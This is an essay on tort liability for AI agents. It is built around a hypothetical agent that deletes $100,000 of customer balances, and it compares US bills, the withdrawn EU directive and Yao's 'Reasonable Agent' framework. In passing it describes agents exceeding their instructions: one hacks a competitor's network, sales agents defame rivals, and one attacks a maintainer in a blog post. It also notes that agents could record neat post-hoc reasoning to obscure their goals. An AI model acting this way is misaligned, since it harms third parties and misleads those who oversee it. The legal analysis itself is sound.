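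Weil's warning is more convincing for crimes than for civil claims, because a careless developer can owe damages even if nobody intended any harm. The deleted accounts raise a different problem, which is that customers could get nothing from the developer even though someone may well have been careless. A clerk who deleted the accounts wouldn't normally have committed a crime, and the rule on purely economic loss could block the customers' civil claims against the developer. More lawsuits wouldn't solve this unless courts changed the rule.

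Others object that it is too early for courts to judge AI companies. Kevin Frazier, a legal researcher at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 that norms for AI were still too new for existing tort law to be a reliable guide, and Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's point has some force when a jury has to decide how carefully an employee should word an instruction, but much less when it has to decide whether software should ask before permanently deleting records, since programmers have used backups and confirmation screens for decades.

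### Proving fault or a defect

The customers would have a much better chance under the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the $100,000 would qualify.

The customers could sue the developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. To prove careless design, they would ordinarily have to propose a safer alternative, such as a confirmation step, much as under the Third Restatement. A court could waive this requirement if it found the design "manifestly unreasonable".

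The court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if the loss was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. The developer would point to the employee's wording as another cause, but that wouldn't defeat the inference if the design also contributed.

The developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill links the safer-alternative test to careless design and doesn't provide a separate test for unreasonably dangerous defects. If courts used the same test for both, customers would gain less from strict liability than its name suggests.

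Bexis (2025), criticising the bill on the Drug and Device Law blog, notes that it has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Under the bill, "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that results, so the customers would have to claim that poor training data was a design defect. They could not rely on Herbosch's suggestion that courts could treat it as a manufacturing defect. Bexis also objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet decided who was liable.

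As a deployer, the firm would be liable only if it substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it. Giving an unclear instruction is neither, nor is granting a permission that the developer built into the product. As long as the developer was in the case and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the firm from the case if it asked. The firm would otherwise take the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach.

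Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer would owe the whole $100,000, even if a jury applying comparative fault would have assigned 30% to the firm. This protects small businesses that can't fix the software they buy, but it also protects a business that gave its agent deletion rights for no good reason and kept no backup. The customers could still sue the firm for breach of contract. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to the sponsors' summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

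The bill is ambiguous about how much the developer and deployer each owe when both are liable. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each owes the full damages, but "portion" suggests that each owes only its own share. If the deployer had no money, whether the customers recovered in full would depend on how a court read that phrase.

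The firm couldn't sue under the bill to recover the $40,000 it spent rebuilding its records, because only governments, individuals and groups of individuals may do so. But the bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, including liability under state law. The firm could therefore bring an ordinary contract claim and argue that a cap of $3,600 is unreasonable.

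Developers will probably object most to the effective date. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even one over a deletion that happened before enactment, which the developer can no longer prevent.

Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The customers could then blame the developer for the missing confirmation step and the firm, as the deployer, for the permissions. To collect from the developer, they would also need the final text to cover purely financial losses.

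### A bill about hacking

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reported the same day that they had introduced it, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

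The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator, whoever runs the agent, would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

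Neither test would help the customers. The firm had given its agent access to its own database, so the agent didn't hack anything.

The bill could apply to other ambiguous instructions. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to "find out what our competitor pays its suppliers", meaning it should search public sources. The agent breaks into the competitor's network and copies the invoices. The owner would probably not be liable, because they had no idea the agent would do this. The developer would be liable if it should have known that the agent could break into networks and did too little to prevent it.

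That difference makes sense, because the developer can test an agent's hacking ability and most shop owners can't. But before the announcement, Hawley had described a plan to punish "reckless" design, which is worse than a failure to take reasonable precautions. If the final text made developers liable only for recklessness, a developer that had made a serious attempt at safeguards would probably escape liability.

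### Liability despite reasonable care

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The customers are third parties, so this could help them a great deal. They wouldn't have to argue about what a confirmation step costs or how often the agent misreads instructions. They would still have to prove that the agent caused their loss, and the draft would have to cover financial harm.

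The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The deletion of the customers' balances seems to fit that description, since nobody intended it.

But a court would have to decide whose intention counts. If the user's does, the developer could argue that the employee had meant "delete" all along, and the customers would have to prove what an employee they had never met was thinking. Making the developer liable for harm that it didn't itself intend would be simpler, though that would cover nearly every accident.

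The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for legislators that addresses much larger disasters. It compares developing the most powerful AI models to blasting or handling toxic chemicals, which can remain dangerous however careful people are. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A court could add up the harm over 12 months.

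The harm from the deleted accounts falls far below these thresholds. Even if an update led the same agent to cause losses of $100,000 at each of 1,000 firms, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the amount required. Prepaid balances may not count as property. The bill exempts deployers and users, so it would not require anyone to compensate the customers.

In a catastrophe, the victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. All the developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and they could then divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm. They couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to smaller companies.

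The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a companion bill that would classify the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers. This bill seems better suited to ordinary accidents, but it would again help the customers only if it covered purely financial loss.

The case for strict liability is strongest if accidents will keep happening despite sensible precautions. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate standard for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, where the owner is liable for any injuries the animal causes, however strong its cage was.

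The comparison to a tiger suits an agent that breaks out of a test environment better than one that misreads "clear out", because a confirmation step would catch most misreadings, while no equally simple precaution makes a tiger safe. For ordinary office tasks, the better argument for holding the developer liable is that it can spread the cost of the remaining mistakes over all its customers.

### Protection for developers and duties to users

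Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of June 2025 would shield developers from various civil lawsuits if they meet certain disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story. The bill targets sensitive medical, legal and financial uses of AI, and the professionals who rely on it in those fields.

Disclosure could make some accidents less likely, because a doctor who knows how a model was tested can judge when to distrust it. But the bill wouldn't cover the deleted accounts, because the employee was doing office administration, not advising a client. Even in a hospital, disclosure wouldn't help much if the agent deleted the allergy records before the doctor could check its work.

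Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate the relationship between an agent and its user. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and rules requiring agents to act like fiduciaries. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, must put the interests of the person they serve first.

These duties would matter if an agent were told to book "a good hotel" and one hotel paid the agent's developer a commission. They would protect the customers less, because a fiduciary's main duties are to the person it serves. A loyal agent can still misunderstand an instruction, so to argue that the agent should have checked what "clear out" meant, the firm would need the fiduciary rules to include a duty of care as well as loyalty.

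### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, while separate EU rules covered defective products.

The proposal would have made such claims easier to prove without making anyone strictly liable. If the customers had shown that the developer carelessly left out a safeguard meant to protect people from this kind of loss, and the omission had probably influenced what the agent did, a court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused the agent's action. The developer could then have tried to prove otherwise. For high-risk AI systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence.

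The customers would still have had to prove the carelessness itself. National law would also have determined whether they could claim for purely financial loss, and countries differ widely on this. The withdrawn proposal would therefore have given them some help with proof, but it would not have guaranteed them compensation.

### How Yao would read the log

Most of these proposals specify in advance who the main defendant should be. Yao would instead have courts choose a rule based on what happened between the user and the agent.

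Yao's framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Two people painting a house, for example, fit their plans to each other's, and each adjusts to what the other does. An AI agent can imitate this without being committed to the shared plan. Its user may trust it as a partner and stop checking its work, so Yao wants courts to identify where the user's plan and the agent's diverged.

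| What the log shows | Comparison with people | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled every step | Using a tool | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| The user set a goal, and the agent chose harmful means | Hiring an independent contractor | Whoever built or deployed the agent without proper limits |
| The agent gave advice, and the user followed it | Relying on a consultant | The developer if it hid the uncertainty, or the user if they ignored clear warnings |
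| The agent pursued a different goal | An employee's frolic | The developer |

Yao's four questions help a court choose between these rules. The first two concern the user's goal and the chain of steps leading from it to the harm. If there is no such chain, or the agent adopted a new goal the user never had a chance to consider, Yao treats the act as a frolic. Otherwise, the agent chose a means to the user's goal, and the contractor comparison applies.

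The third question concerns the agent's permissions. The fourth concerns high-risk steps taken without confirmation. A court can use the answer to determine whether the agent should have asked first, but not whether it was still pursuing the user's goal. Yao also counts a step as high-risk if it has legal consequences or goes outside the user's ordinary environment.

Deleting inactive accounts is a means of "clearing them out", so the contractor comparison would apply, and the employee wouldn't automatically be liable for the deletion. The customers would have a better claim against the developer for leaving out a confirmation step and against the firm for letting the agent delete records.

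It would be a frolic if the agent had instead stopped clearing accounts and begun emailing customers about cryptocurrency. Nobody at the firm had asked for anything like this, so Yao would relieve the user of all liability and make the developer strictly liable for defective design.

Yao's framework interprets existing tort law, so it can help a court identify the careless party. But it doesn't remove the usual rule against claims for purely economic loss, which seriously limits its usefulness to these customers.

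### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four requirements. The agent must include a confirmation step before any high-risk action. It must disclose its uncertainty and sources when it gives advice that someone might rely on. During long tasks, it must periodically check that it is still doing what the user wants, for example by renewing its permissions. Whoever controls the logging must keep records that reveal any tampering.

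The agent that deleted the accounts failed the first requirement. The customers would only have to show, from the log and the product's design, that the agent could permanently delete records without asking. They wouldn't need to explain why the model chose "delete" over "archive".

Yao would treat a missing log as evidence of a defective design. A court could assume that the log would have been unfavourable to whoever controlled it, or make that party disprove the customers' claim. Yao would go further than the American federal rule on lost evidence, which requires proof of intent before jurors can presume that the evidence was unfavourable.

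The standard is attractive partly because a court can check whether a safety feature exists without judging a model's reasoning. But developers might add features that nobody can use, such as confirmation requests too frequent for anyone to read. Yao acknowledges that this could happen and recommends experiments to find out which safeguards work. A court should therefore ask whether the feature existed and how many users noticed when testers deliberately inserted a wrong action.

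### Would users escape too easily?

The contractor comparison has the same weakness as Soder and colleagues' proposed autonomy levels, because a vaguer instruction can make the person who gave it look less responsible. An employee who typed "delete every account with no login for 90 days" would have chosen the harmful means, while one who typed "clear out" would not.

Yao limits the protection for users, who could share the fault if they had knowingly given the agent broad authority over contracts or payments. The operator of a publishing agent could also be liable for ignoring warning signs. But these examples concern people who knew what they were risking, and most people who write a careless instruction don't realise that it has another meaning.

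Here too, courts could judge the wording of the instruction separately. People who hire contractors can still be liable for choosing one carelessly or giving careless instructions. The employee, and the firm through the employee, could bear part of the fault for typing "clear out" even if neither controlled the deletion.

### Chosen means or a different goal?

It is harder to distinguish an agent that chose a bad way to pursue its assigned goal from one that pursued a different goal. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be "more aggressive". The agents then defame competitors in a small fraction of tens of thousands of sales conversations. The question is whether to blame the company that gave the instruction or the startup that built the agents.

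The same conversations can be described in two ways. In the first, the agents were still trying to sell and chose defamation as a means, so the company could share the liability if it had knowingly accepted the risk. In the second, they had stopped selling and started attacking competitors, so the company would owe nothing under Yao's framework and the startup would be strictly liable.

An agent's log of its reasoning might not help determine who is liable, because the agent can connect almost any insult to a sale by listing "reduce the buyer's confidence in the competitor" as a step. A developer that wanted to avoid strict liability could train its agents to record a neat chain of reasons for everything they do.

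The same problem arises when Yao discusses the blog post attacking Shambaugh, the software maintainer. Yao classifies the post's hostile content as moving towards a different goal because the operator had not asked for it. But the agent's job included proposing code changes, and pressuring a maintainer who has rejected one could be a means of getting it accepted.

A court could rely less on the agent's stated reasons and ask whether an ordinary user would recognise the harmful step as a way of doing the job. A user would readily recognise deletion as one, but probably not defamation, even for an aggressive salesperson. Many cases would fall in between, and too much depends on the classification if it can relieve the company of all liability, because the company might have left the agents running despite weeks of complaints.

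Strict liability would also leave a burden on the injured competitor. Yao bases it on defective design, and many American courts would require the competitor to propose a safer alternative design.

### Giving the agent duties or debts

The proposals described so far place liability on people and companies. *Law-Following AI* proposes giving agents themselves a duty to obey the law, which developers would have to build into them. This could prevent an agent from breaking into a network when told to "find out what our competitor pays". The agent should reject that interpretation because a human employee would be expected to.

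Such a duty is less useful for the deleted accounts. A firm may usually delete its own records, and the agent would have had to realise that deleting these might stop customers from claiming their money. Most harm from following instructions too literally involves acts that are legal in other circumstances. The agent needs to ask what the user meant, which is more a matter of care than of obedience.

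*How to Count AIs* argues for identifying agents so that the law can hold them accountable. Agents are hard to identify because one agent may use several models, run as hundreds of copies or start other agents to help it. If 300 copies are working in the same database, the customers need to know which one deleted their accounts and who was running it. In this case the firm's records would show both, but a victim of an anonymous agent on the internet might have nobody to sue.

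Once the law could identify an agent, it could also let the agent hold money and owe debts, as a company does. One objection is that the agent may not have enough money to pay its debts. If it held $5,000 and owed customers $100,000, each customer would recover five cents of each dollar owed.

If the law let victims sue an AI agent itself, the agent's owners could use it to avoid liability. A business might keep the profits, leave the agent with almost nothing and tell victims to collect from the software. Legislators could require every agent to carry insurance, or make its owners pay whatever the agent could not. But if the owners always had to pay the difference, victims would gain little from being able to sue the agent.

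LawAI, a legal research institute, advises Congress to assign liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. It also recommends joint and several liability and suggests limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill states that an AI model isn't a legal person. Denying models legal personhood seems safer for now, since the people who can add a confirmation step or remove a permission are easier to identify than an agent's assets. The law could still require agents to carry an identifier that leads victims to those people.

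### Incentives, compensation and cost

Strict liability for developers would do most to compensate the customers, because they would have the least to prove. Its effect on safety depends on the mistakes that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care.

Suppose, as before, that the agent's misreadings cost an average of $500 per bulk deletion, and that a $1 confirmation step catches 98% of them. The remaining loss averages $10 per deletion. Under a fault rule, a developer that added the step would probably owe nothing for the other 2%, so the customers or the firm would bear that loss.

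Now suppose the developer could prevent that loss too by spending $4 per deletion on better training. A perfectly informed court would call the developer careless for not doing so. In practice, the customers would have to discover the training method, prove that it worked and persuade a jury that it was worth the cost. Under strict liability, the developer would have a reason to spend $4 to save $10, and nobody would have to prove anything about training.

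If no such method existed, the developer would pay the $10 and probably add it to the price. A firm that saved $50 by using the agent would still buy it, while one that saved $6 would go back to deleting accounts by hand. The second firm's choice is a good result if the $6 was the agent's only benefit, because the expected harm was larger. But if the agent also benefited people who paid nothing for it, the higher price could stop some worthwhile uses.

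The main risk of making only the developer pay is that the firm has less reason to take precautions, such as restricting permissions and keeping backups. Under the AI LEAD Act, those precautions would matter little when a solvent developer was available. A better rule would let the customers collect all their damages from the developer, then let the developer recover a share from the firm if it had been careless. The customers would get their money quickly, and the firm would still have a reason to be careful.

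Fault rules cost careful developers less, which matters for a small company that couldn't survive one $100,000 judgment. But they make victims pay for lawyers and experts, and many people who had lost $200 each wouldn't sue unless they could do so as a group. Rules that apply only to catastrophes would have little effect on ordinary products, but they also wouldn't help victims of smaller harms.

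| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would pay for the deleted accounts | What the customers would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | The developer, or the firm if the developer couldn't pay | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and that it caused the loss |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer or the firm, if the final text covers financial loss | A failure to take care to prevent foreseeable harm |
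| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Nobody, because the agent didn't hack anything | Not applicable |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released in October 2026 | The developer, if the final text covers financial loss | That the agent caused the loss, but not that the developer was careless |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably the developer, if the final text covers financial loss | That the model took an unintended action that harmed them |
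| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Model bill | Nobody, because the loss is far too small | Not applicable |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | Nobody, because the employee wasn't giving professional advice | Not applicable |
| AI AGENT Act | Proposed | Probably nobody, because the main duties are to the user | Probably not applicable |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | The developer or the firm, if national law covered financial loss | Carelessness, with some help in proving causation |
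| Yao's framework | Academic proposal | The developer or the firm, if the court allowed a claim for financial loss | From the log, that the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation |
| Debts owed by the agent itself | Academic idea | The agent, up to the money it holds | Which agent deleted the accounts, and that it broke a duty |
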